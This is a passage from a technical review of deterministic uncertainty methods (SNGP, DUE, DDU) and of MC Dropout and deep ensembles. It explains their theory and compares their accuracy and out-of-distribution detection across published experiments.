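SNGP, DUE and DDU are designed to prevent feature collapse without DUQ's gradient penalty. All three use a looser constraint, which limits how much each layer of the network can stretch distances, but they compute uncertainty in different ways. On clean CIFAR test sets, SNGP and DDU are at most a few tenths of a percentage point less accurate than an ordinary softmax network. They also detect unfamiliar images somewhat better in most cases, though the limit on stretching may contribute little to that improvement.

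### Distance from the training data

An ordinary output layer gives each class k a weight vector β_k and computes the class's logit as h(x)·β_k, where h(x) is the list of features for input x. Confidence rises as the features move away from the boundary between two classes. If the features of a house number lie far on the lorry side of a boundary, the network classifies it as a lorry with near certainty, even if no training picture has similar features.

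In their 2020 paper on SNGP, Liu and colleagues argue that uncertainty should instead grow with distance from the training data, a property they call distance awareness. Their argument concerns the worst case. Training data carries no information about labels outside its own source, so they ask which prediction does least badly if those labels turn out as unfavourably as possible. For a broad family of loss functions, including the log loss, the answer for K classes is

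p(y|x) = P(familiar) × p_model(y|x) + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

Suppose a ten-class network is 95% confident that a picture shows a lorry, but the picture has a 50% chance of coming from the training source. The best worst-case confidence is then 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10%, or 52.5%.

In the longer 2022 version, Liu and colleagues concede that this is conservative. A pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is much more like a CIFAR-10 lorry than a frog, so spreading the probability evenly over all ten classes ignores a reasonable guess. The formula also doesn't specify how to estimate P(familiar). Distance from the training data is an obvious candidate, but the output layer receives only features, so for this to work, distances between features have to reflect distances between inputs.

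### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A feature extractor h satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition if there are two positive constants, L₁ and L₂, such that for every pair of inputs

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the inputs. The lower bound makes the features sensitive: two different inputs cannot land on the same point, which rules out complete feature collapse. The upper bound makes them smooth, so a tiny change in the pixels cannot move the features very far.

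Residual networks are well suited to this condition. Suppose that the correction g(x) that each block adds to its input changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1. If the inputs are a distance d apart, the corrections can push them together or apart by at most αd, so their distance after the block is between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d. Each further block multiplies the bounds again. For a network with L layers, of which L − 1 are residual blocks and the last is the output layer, the constants are

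L₁ = (1 − α)^(L−1) and L₂ = (1 + α)^(L−1)

In a small network with L = 4 and α = 0.5, the lower constant is 0.5³ = 0.125 and the upper one is 1.5³ = 3.375. Two pictures that start 10 units apart end up between 1.25 and 33.75 units apart.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. The Wide ResNet-28-10 used in most of these experiments has twelve residual blocks, and at α = 0.5 the constants become 0.00024 and about 130. A network could then shrink the distance between an image of a lorry and an image of a house number by a factor of 4,000 without violating the bound. At α = 0.1 the constants are tighter, at 0.28 and 3.1, but each block can make only small corrections.

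### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation keeps α down by limiting the weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch any difference between two inputs. After each training step, SNGP estimates this norm, λ, and rescales the matrix if the norm exceeds a chosen limit c:

W ← cW/λ if λ > c

For example, a matrix that multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3. With c = 0.9, the rescaled matrix multiplies the two directions by 0.9 and 0.15. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. One iteration per training step is enough, so the method takes far less compute than DUQ's penalty.

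Limiting the spectral norm only limits stretching. A plain layer can meet that limit and still multiply some direction by zero, which erases any differences between inputs along that direction. The lower bound on distances comes from the residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output.

Spectral normalisation might reduce accuracy less than DUQ's penalty does, because it leaves a layer unchanged if its norm is below c and adds no term to the loss that could conflict with classification. A very small c would still be harmful, because it would force every correction towards zero, as DUQ's penalty may do. Liu and colleagues therefore treat c as a setting to tune on validation data.

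They also call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable". The theorem assumes that the input and the features have the same number of dimensions, but a ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture into 512 features, so some differences between pictures must be lost.

Choosing which distance to preserve is also a problem. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change thousands of pixel values without changing what it shows. The 2022 paper proves that bounds on pixel distance also imply bounds on a more meaningful distance, but the implied bounds loosen in proportion to the mismatch between the two distances.

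### SNGP's output layer

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) combines this feature extractor with a Gaussian process in place of the usual output layer. The process measures the similarity of two pictures by their features:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

If a new picture isn't similar to any training picture, all these similarities are close to zero, so its logits move towards zero and their variance rises to its maximum.

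An exact Gaussian process for CIFAR-10 would need a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix of similarities, and the cost of inverting it grows with the cube of its size. SNGP avoids this with random features. It draws a matrix V and a vector b at random, never trains them, and computes 1,024 numbers for each picture:

Φ(x) = √(2/1024) · cos(−V h(x) + b)

The dot product of two such lists approximates the similarity between their inputs. The logit for class k is Φ(x)·β_k. SNGP trains the weights β_k together with the feature extractor, using ordinary cross-entropy and a small penalty on large weights.

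The variance requires one extra pass through the training data, during the last epoch. SNGP adds up a matrix over all training pictures and inverts it:

Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik (1 − p_ik) Φ_i Φ_iᵀ

Here p_ik is the predicted probability that training picture i belongs to class k. The variance for a new picture is Φᵀ Σ_k Φ, which is low if many training pictures have similar features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for one of 99%, so a training picture with a confident prediction reduces the variance much less than one with an uncertain prediction.

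In the 2022 version, the final probabilities are

softmax(logits / √(1 + (π/8) · variance))

For the logits 6, 3 and 0, a variance of zero gives the usual 95% confidence. A variance of 10 divides the logits by 2.2 and lowers the confidence to 75%. All the classes share one variance in these experiments, so every logit is divided by the same number. The largest logit therefore remains the largest, and neither the predicted class nor the accuracy changes.

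In the 2020 experiments, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image at test time, compared with 3.9 for a softmax network and 38 for an ensemble of ten networks.

### SNGP's accuracy and detection

In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained each Wide ResNet-28-10 model ten times. They also tested the two parts of SNGP separately, using a softmax network with spectral normalisation and a network with the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation.

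| Model (2020) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUPR against SVHN | AUPR against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUPR against SVHN | AUPR against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96.0% | 0.781 | 0.835 | 79.8% | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.974 | 0.859 | 79.9% | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.976 | 0.887 | 79.2% | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.990 | 0.905 | 79.9% | 0.923 | 0.801 |
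| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 0.964 | 0.888 | 80.2% | 0.888 | 0.780 |

SNGP lowered test accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.1 on CIFAR-100, leaving it essentially unchanged. It detected unfamiliar inputs better than every other method, including the ensemble, in all four comparisons. On CIFAR-100, neither part of SNGP helped on its own, but the combination did.

The softmax network's AUPR of 0.781 against SVHN already looked wrong in the comparison with DUQ, and the sizes of the test sets give another reason to doubt it. SVHN has about 26,000 test images and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, so if the SVHN images count as the positives, a detector with no skill would have an AUPR of about 0.72. A score of 0.781 would then make the softmax network only slightly better than chance at a task on which other groups found it fairly good.

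The 2022 paper does not repeat or explain the figure. Its CIFAR results use AUROC, and Liu and colleagues replaced the Dempster–Shafer uncertainty score they had used in 2020 with plain softmax confidence. The Dempster–Shafer score depends on the overall size of the logits and tends to favour distance-aware models.

| Model (2022) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC against SVHN | AUROC against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC against SVHN | AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
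|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.8% | 0.946 | 0.893 | 80.4% | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.945 | 0.894 | 80.5% | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.8% | 0.964 | 0.902 | 80.3% | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 95.7% | 0.960 | 0.902 | 80.3% | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.4% | 0.947 | 0.914 | 82.5% | 0.812 | 0.814 |

The 0.19 gap between the softmax network and the one with spectral normalisation has disappeared, with scores of 0.946 and 0.945. AUPR and AUROC are not directly comparable, but a real gap that large in one would almost certainly show up in the other. The 0.781 is probably an error, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating what SNGP gains.

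SNGP still does well in the later results, but its gains are smaller. It loses 0.1 points of accuracy on both datasets, which is within the noise. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers (SVHN) is higher than the softmax network's by 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on CIFAR-100. For near-OOD images the gain is under 0.01, and the ensemble does better. Using the Dempster–Shafer score raises SNGP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.960 to 0.984, so the choice of score matters more here than the choice between SNGP and softmax.

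Nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR comes from the Gaussian process layer. Using spectral normalisation as well slightly lowered the AUROC for detecting SVHN images on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.011 on CIFAR-100. That increase is only about 1.2 standard errors if the reported spreads are standard deviations.

SNGP also works with far more classes than DUQ does. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy with SNGP and 76.2% with softmax. Its calibration error was 0.013 with SNGP, compared with 0.032 with softmax.

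Outside images, spectral normalisation seems more useful. The same group trained BERT, a language model, to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 types and tested it on requests of other types. Softmax had an AUROC of 0.897, the Gaussian process layer alone had 0.941, and adding spectral normalisation to that layer raised it to 0.969. Spectral normalisation alone lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and the Gaussian process alone by 0.6, yet SNGP, which combines them, was 0.1 points more accurate than softmax. In a test on bacterial DNA, with ten known classes and sixty later-discovered ones as the OOD set, SNGP improved accuracy from 84.4% to 85.7% and AUROC from 0.640 to 0.672.

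Two other groups have trained SNGP, and neither found a substantial loss of accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues got 96.04% on CIFAR-10, against 95.98% for softmax, and 80.00% on CIFAR-100, against 80.26%. Postels and colleagues got 90.3% and 61.1%, against 88.2% and 61.0%. Detection was less consistent. In the Mukhoti group's experiments, SNGP separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than softmax did (0.911 against 0.894), but it was no better at detecting house numbers and was worse at separating CIFAR-100 from Tiny-ImageNet (0.789 against 0.815).

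### DUE

Van Amersfoort and other members of the DUQ group introduced DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimator) in 2021. It uses the same kind of feature extractor as SNGP, with residual connections and spectral normalisation, but approximates the Gaussian process with learned inducing points instead of random features. These points are positions in feature space that stand in for the full training set, so the process compares a new picture with them rather than with 50,000 training pictures. DUE trains the points and the network together, puts the average logits through a softmax, and uses the entropy of the resulting probabilities (how evenly they are spread) as its uncertainty score.

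Inducing points can behave differently from SNGP's random features far from the data. On a one-dimensional toy problem, Liu and colleagues found that random features closely matched an exact Gaussian process, apart from small ripples. With inducing points, predictions far from the data depended on where the points lay. The researchers stressed that this did not show random features to be better in general.

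*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) examines which design choices matter in DUE and one other method. The choice of kernel hardly affected DUE's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which stayed between 71.7% and 71.9% with five different kernels. Using different learning rates for the feature extractor and the Gaussian process helped considerably more. The experiments do not include a matching softmax network, so they do not show whether DUE lowers accuracy.

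### DDU: a density fitted after training

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether these special output layers are necessary. Their method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, and makes minor changes to the standard ResNet to keep it sensitive to its input.

After training, DDU passes the training pictures through the network once more and records their features, z. It computes the mean and the covariance matrix of the features in each class, which define one Gaussian per class. The density of a new picture's features is the sum over the classes, each weighted by its share q(y) of the training data:

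q(z) = Σ_y q(z|y) q(y)

DDU treats a picture as unfamiliar when its density is low, and it needs no OOD pictures for this step. The softmax layer still makes the prediction, so fitting the density cannot change the accuracy. Among familiar pictures, the entropy of the softmax probabilities shows which ones are ambiguous.

An example with a single feature shows the difference between the two scores. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the feature is centred on −2 in one and 2 in the other, with standard deviation 1 in both.

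| Feature | Softmax confidence | Density | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.20 | Familiar and clear |
| 0 | 50% | 0.05 | Ambiguous, still fairly familiar |
| 10 | Practically 100% | 0.0000000000000025 | Unfamiliar |

The softmax layer is most confident about the feature at 10, which is nothing like either class. The density identifies it immediately.

DUQ cannot distinguish ambiguous pictures from unfamiliar ones. An ambiguous picture lies between two centroids, but the kernel falls so quickly with distance that the picture seems as far from both as an unfamiliar one does.

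### Why one mixture model may not do both jobs

The class Gaussians could also make the predictions, by choosing the class with the highest q(y|z). Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because of what they call an objective mismatch. They state it as a proposition with three parts:

1. A classifier is well calibrated when it maximises the conditional log-likelihood, log p(y|z).
2. A density estimate is best when it maximises the marginal log-likelihood, log q(z).
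3. A mixture model with one component per class might not be able to maximise both at once.

The usual way of fitting the Gaussians, with one mean and covariance per class, maximises log q(y, z), which is the sum of log q(y|z) and log q(z). The fit that maximises this sum may not maximise either term. If a mixture with one Gaussian per class does maximise both terms, it must be the one this method produces, but such a mixture does not always exist.

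Label noise shows how the conflict arises. If annotators randomly swap 4% of the labels in the earlier example, where the two classes are centred on −2 and 2, each class contains a few features from the other cluster. Its fitted mean therefore moves inwards to 1.84 (or −1.84), and its standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.27. The estimated density at the centre of a cluster falls from 0.20 to about 0.16, which is too low. The fitted Gaussians also give the likelier label a probability of 99.99% at a feature value of 4, but the correct probability is 96% because 4% of labels are swapped.

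Ignoring the labels and fitting one Gaussian to each cluster would fix the density. But the mixture would then give one label a probability of almost 100% at 4, which makes its predictions even more overconfident. The group shows the same conflict with three synthetic classes and 4% label noise, where the best solutions for label prediction, for density and for the sum of the two objectives all differ.

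DDU avoids the conflict by using a softmax layer to predict labels and a separate mixture model to estimate density. But both rely on features that the network learned only for classification, which may not suit density estimation.

### DDU's results

Mukhoti and colleagues averaged these CIFAR-10 results over 25 runs on a Wide ResNet-28-10. The ensemble's uncertainty score is the entropy of its averaged prediction.

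| Model | Accuracy | AUROC against SVHN | AUROC against CIFAR-100 | AUROC against Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.98% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 96.04% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 95.97% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.59% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU is 0.01 points less accurate than the softmax network, and its AUROC is 0.02 to 0.034 higher, a gain many times the reported spread. It detects unfamiliar pictures about as well as the ensemble with roughly a fifth of the training compute, although the ensemble is 0.6 points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, DDU is 0.7 points more accurate than softmax (80.98% versus 80.26%) and has a higher AUROC against Tiny-ImageNet (0.831 versus 0.815).

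These results are the clearest evidence so far that better detection does not require lower accuracy. They do not show which part of DDU is responsible, because DDU differs from the softmax network in both its spectral normalisation and its uncertainty score.

Detection was much harder on ImageNet. The OOD set was ImageNet-O, which contains pictures that ordinary classifiers tend to mistake for one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.507, which is practically chance. An ensemble of three reached 0.555 and DDU reached 0.594, but even that is too weak to rely on. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU's AUROC was only 0.517.

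The failure on VGG-16 fits the theory that density needs well-behaved features, but VGG-16 differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways and was about two points less accurate.

DDU also becomes cumbersome with many classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so storing a covariance matrix for each of 1,000 classes takes about 4.2 billion numbers, or 17 gigabytes at standard precision. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training pictures, too few to estimate such a matrix without some correction. Mukhoti's group did run DDU on ImageNet, so Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call density methods of this kind computationally prohibitive at that scale. Still, SNGP's single 1,024 by 1,024 matrix is easier to handle.

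### Does preserving distance explain the gains?

If these methods work because they preserve distance, a stronger constraint should improve the uncertainty scores, at least up to a point. The rotated-digit experiment by Postels and colleagues included DUQ, SNGP and DDU. For DUQ, a stronger penalty went with worse misclassification detection.

The correlation between the regularisation setting and misclassification detection was 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU. A smaller setting means a stronger constraint in both methods, but it is unclear whether the group reversed the scale before computing the correlations, so the signs are hard to interpret. Since the signs are opposite, a stronger constraint went with worse misclassification detection in one of the two methods. The group also found no strong relationship between the setting and OOD detection. Their explanation is that distances between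 pixels mean little for images.

This may not be a fair test of the theory, because the description of the network includes no residual connections. Without them, spectral normalisation provides only the upper bound, so the experiment would not test the bi-Lipschitz condition.

The same study found a more practical weakness in DDU. The group trained each method on CIFAR with a ResNet-50, then tested it on test images altered by 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The AUROCs here measure how well each method detects misclassifications.

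| Model | Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-10 | AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| MC Dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.818 |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.635 |

DDU kept its accuracy but was much worse than plain softmax at finding its own mistakes. In simulated street scenes, where the group lowered the sun and added rain, its AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. SNGP did much better than DDU. The group concludes that SNGP was the only method of its kind to outperform softmax consistently, but in the street scenes it scored slightly lower, with an AUROC of 0.853 compared with 0.854 for softmax.

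DDU did poorly partly because the group that tested it ranked predictions by density alone. Mukhoti's group recommends using density to spot unfamiliar pictures and softmax entropy to judge the familiar ones. A slightly blurred lorry is unfamiliar, but the network may classify it correctly. Still, anyone who sends every low-density picture to a human would include many that the network had right.

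Charpentier and colleagues separated the effect of spectral normalisation from that of residual connections. They trained DUE and NatPN, which scores uncertainty by the density of the features, in three versions: without residual connections, with them, and with spectral normalisation added to them. The constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, which nearly every modern image network already has.

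Spectral normalisation improved OOD detection on the simpler tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. The spectral norm limits that worked best were loose, at c = 4 for DUE and c = 5 for NatPN. These limits let a layer stretch distances four- or fivefold, so α can exceed 1 and the theorem no longer provides a lower bound. In toy experiments, networks with such loose limits behaved much like networks with residual connections alone.

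The loose limits may also explain why these methods are so accurate. A constraint that rarely binds can do little to harm classification or improve detection. This fits the 2022 results for SNGP on CIFAR, where spectral normalisation alone changed neither accuracy nor AUROC by more than the noise. It fits the chatbot results less well, because the constraint clearly affected both measures there.

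Accuracy can also fall in ways that clean test data do not show. Charpentier's group found that the bi-Lipschitz constraint lowered accuracy on shifted data, meaning pictures of the same classes under different conditions. One of their examples is a network that is trained on grey digits and then has to classify coloured ones. Having to preserve differences in colour may lead to errors that a network free to ignore colour would avoid. SNGP does not show the same problem on corrupted photographs. In the 2022 experiments, its accuracy on them was 79.3% for CIFAR-10, against 79.0% for softmax, and 41.1% against 40.5% for ImageNet. Whether the constraint lowers accuracy probably depends on whether the shift changes something that an unconstrained network would have learned to ignore.

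## MC Dropout and ensembles: what averaging does to accuracy

MC Dropout and deep ensembles average several predictions for each input and use how much those predictions disagree as a sign of uncertainty. Ensembles raised accuracy in nearly every experiment covered here, but they require training several networks, while MC Dropout requires only one. MC Dropout changed accuracy on clean CIFAR and ImageNet images by half a percentage point or less in either direction, though in one case it lowered accuracy on corrupted images by almost three points.

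### Dropout during and after training

Dropout reduces overfitting by setting the outputs of a random selection of the network's units to zero for each training picture. At a dropout rate of 0.5, about half the units are off at a time, and the selection changes with each picture, which keeps units from becoming dependent on particular other units. At test time, engineers normally switch dropout off and run a single pass with every unit active. To compensate for the extra active units, they either scale the weights down at test time or scale up the outputs of the remaining units during training.

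MC Dropout (the MC stands for Monte Carlo, or estimation by random sampling) leaves dropout on at test time. It passes the same picture through the network T times, each time with a new random mask of switched-off units, and averages the probabilities:

p(class k) ≈ (1/T) Σ_t p(class k | mask t)

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave this procedure a theoretical basis. In Bayesian inference, the training data make some sets of weights more plausible than others, and a prediction should average over the plausible ones. Gal and Ghahramani proved that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximates Bayesian inference for a deep Gaussian process. Each random mask acts as a draw from the plausible weights.

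MC Dropout works on any network already trained with dropout. In one demonstration, networks trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide made a prediction for a point far outside the data. The full pass gave an absurd value with no warning. MC Dropout's value was also absurd, but its passes disagreed widely, so a user would have known not to trust it.

### Two ways to lose accuracy

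MC Dropout can lower accuracy both during training and at test time, and many reports don't separate the two effects. A dropout rate that is too high for the network leaves it with too little capacity during training, so it learns a worse classifier. Sampling at test time can then lower accuracy a little more, because every pass drops some of the network's units.

Three measurements are needed to separate the accuracy lost by training with dropout from the accuracy lost by sampling at test time. Suppose a network trained without dropout has an accuracy of 95.0%, the same architecture trained with dropout gets 94.6% in a single pass with all units active, and averaging 30 sampled passes gives 94.5%. The total loss is 0.5 points, with 0.4 from training and 0.1 from sampling.

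A user can avoid losing accuracy to sampling by taking the label from a full pass and using the sampled passes only for the uncertainty score. Recovering the accuracy lost by training with dropout calls for a lower dropout rate instead. A network that overfits, however, may well become more accurate when trained with dropout.

### How an average picks a class

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and three passes give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Two of the three passes give B the higher probability, but the first is confident enough in A to raise A's average to 0.567, so MC Dropout predicts A.

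If the true class is B, the averaged prediction is wrong even though two of the three passes were right. Yet its log loss (another name for cross-entropy) is 1.21 bits, lower than the three passes' average of 1.60. The log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual predictions. Accuracy has no such guarantee, which is one reason averaging tends to improve calibration more reliably than accuracy.

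A full pass can also disagree with the sampled average. If the only dropout layer comes just before the output layer, a full pass gives the average of the logits over all masks, while MC Dropout averages the probabilities. For example, with two classes, A and B, three equally likely masks might give A probabilities of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.46, so MC Dropout predicts B. Averaging the logits gives a probability of 0.65, so the full pass predicts A. Such reversals only happen on borderline pictures and can go either way, so sampling should usually reduce accuracy only slightly.

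### Splitting the uncertainty in two

For two classes, the entropy of a prediction runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (a coin toss):

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and expected entropy is the average entropy of the separate passes. Their difference is the mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree. Researchers usually treat the expected entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

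| Probability of A in three passes | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.987 | 0.804 | 0.183 |
| 0.567, 0.567, 0.567 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0 |
| 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.006 |

The top two rows have the same average and so the same predictive entropy, but the passes disagree only in the top row. The bottom row shows a weakness that *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) describes for retinal images. When a network is confident, the dropout masks often change the probability too little to produce real disagreement, so the mutual information is close to zero even if the prediction is wrong.

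### Dropout rate, number of passes and batch normalisation

The dropout rate largely determines how much the passes disagree. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a very simple network that adds up K weights, each of which survives dropout with probability p. Trained to predict targets with an average of ȳ, its output has the variance

K p (1 − p) ȳ² / (Kp − p + 1)²

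With 500 weights and an average target of 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. The formula does not include the number of training examples, which is a problem for the Bayesian interpretation because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. In the experiments, making the targets ten times as spread out also barely changed the variance. Larger networks behaved similarly, but all of them were regression models rather than classifiers.

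The overall size of the disagreement affects calibration but not the ranking of inputs, so the dropout rate needs tuning for calibration. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, used three search algorithms to choose the rate along with other settings. On a toy dataset of two noisy circles, the best search cut calibration error from 7.2% to 3.4% at the lowest noise level and left accuracy unchanged. Across all their datasets, they report average gains of 2–3% in accuracy and in a measure of how well uncertainty matches errors. They also added an entropy term to the loss, so the gains may not all come from the dropout rate. As written in the paper, that term penalises uncertainty on wrong predictions as well as right ones, even though the method is meant to make a network unsure of its mistakes.

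The number of passes matters mostly for borderline inputs. For example, if a picture's probability of class A averages 0.55 over all possible masks, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of ten passes has a standard error of 0.063. That average falls below 0.5 about one time in five, which flips the label. With 100 passes, this happens less than 1% of the time. If A's average probability were 0.9, ten passes would be enough.

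In Maganti's experiments, segmentation quality was the same with 5 passes as with 30. The AUROC for detecting wrong pixels rose from 0.811 with 5 passes to 0.836 with 10. Going from 10 to 30 passes tripled the running time but barely changed the AUROC.

Sampling with MC Dropout could be more accurate than a full pass in a network that applies dropout before batch normalisation. Batch normalisation, which most image networks use, rescales each unit's output using a mean and variance recorded during training. If dropout comes first, the recorded variance includes the dropout noise. Consider a unit whose output has mean 1 and variance 1. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 sets the output to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise, which keeps the mean at 1 but raises the variance to 3. In a full pass the variance is 1 again, but the layer still divides by √3, so the signal has only 58% of its normal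 spread. MC Dropout avoids this mismatch because the noise is still present.

The quickest way to turn on dropout at test time is to put the whole network in training mode, but this also makes batch normalisation use the mean and variance of the current test batch. A picture's predicted label can then depend on which other pictures are in the batch. Turning on only the dropout layers avoids this.

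### The same weights with and without sampling

The cleanest evidence on sampling comes from running the same trained network with and without MC dropout. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) made this comparison for eleven ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, averaging 30 dropout passes for each. Accuracy fell in all eleven, by 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points.

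| Network | Full pass | MC Dropout | Loss (points) | Change in misclassification AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Large | 74.04% | 74.00% | 0.04 | −0.007 |
| MobileNetV3 Small | 67.67% | 67.55% | 0.12 | −0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88% | 71.81% | 0.07 | −0.014 |
| VGG11 | 70.37% | 70.21% | 0.16 | −0.020 |
| VGG11, no batch normalisation | 69.02% | 68.95% | 0.07 | −0.023 |
| VGG13 | 71.59% | 71.43% | 0.16 | −0.019 |
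| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 69.93% | 69.71% | 0.22 | −0.019 |
| VGG16 | 73.36% | 73.33% | 0.03 | −0.017 |
| VGG16, no batch normalisation | 71.59% | 71.47% | 0.12 | −0.017 |
| VGG19 | 74.22% | 74.17% | 0.05 | −0.015 |
| VGG19, no batch normalisation | 72.38% | 72.37% | 0.01 | −0.016 |

The average loss is about 0.1 percentage points, or 50 of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Any single row could be noise, but all eleven networks lost accuracy, which is harder to attribute to chance. The eleven results aren't fully independent, though, because the networks were tested on the same pictures and several are closely related.

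Batch normalisation made no difference here, as the four VGG networks with it lost an average of 0.10 points, compared with 0.11 for the four without it. This is a weak test because the variance mismatch cannot arise in VGG, where the dropout layers come after all the batch normalisation layers.

Misclassification detection also got worse in every network, but some of the drop may come from a change of score rather than from dropout. Galil and colleagues scored the full pass by its softmax confidence and MC Dropout by its predictive entropy, and with 1,000 classes the two can rank pictures very differently. A prediction that splits 60% to 40% between two classes has an entropy of 0.97 bits. One that gives 70% to its top class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 has an entropy of 3.87 bits, yet it is less likely to be wrong.

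In the same group's *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), by contrast, MC Dropout improved the detection of pictures from unfamiliar classes, most clearly when those classes were easy to tell from the known ones. This time the group also computed entropy from a single full pass. MC Dropout did only slightly better than that, so a good part of the improvement came from using entropy, which requires no extra passes.

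A medical study found a much larger benefit from sampling. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, trained networks to recognise diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. They trained nine networks with a dropout rate of 0.2, then tested each with a full pass and with 100 sampled passes. Accuracy on all 53,576 test images was 84.2% for the full pass and 84.5% with sampling, a difference well within the noise. (Calling every eye healthy would score 80.8%.)

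The networks then referred the half of the images they were least certain about to a doctor. On the remaining 26,800 images, accuracy was 86.1% with the full pass and 91.3% with sampling, a difference of roughly 1,400 wrong diagnoses.

The choice of score does not explain this gap, because with only two classes, ranking by entropy and ranking by closeness to 50% give the same order. The improvement must come from the averaging. The full pass did surprisingly badly. Referring half the images at random gave 84.8%, only 1.3 points less than using the full pass's confidence. The benefit of sampling may be much smaller for a network whose ordinary confidence is more informative, as it was in the ImageNet experiments.

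### Comparisons that merge training and sampling

Most other studies compare MC Dropout with a separately trained or loosely described baseline, so the differences they report may include both kinds of loss. The table gives accuracy for classification, mean intersection over union (IoU) for street scenes and Dice for blood vessels. IoU and Dice measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100%. For comparison, the table includes rows from Filos and colleagues, which use the same weights for the two left-hand columns.

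| Source | Test | Single network | MC Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Postels and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Postels and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 62.8% |
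| Postels and colleagues | Street photographs (IoU) | 50.3% | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| Postels and colleagues | Simulated driving (IoU) | 42.2% | 41.0% | 42.8% |
| Filos and colleagues | Retinal images | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Filos and colleagues | Retinal images from another population | 76.5% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Maganti | Retinal blood vessels (Dice) | 73.6% | 76.3% | 77.1% |

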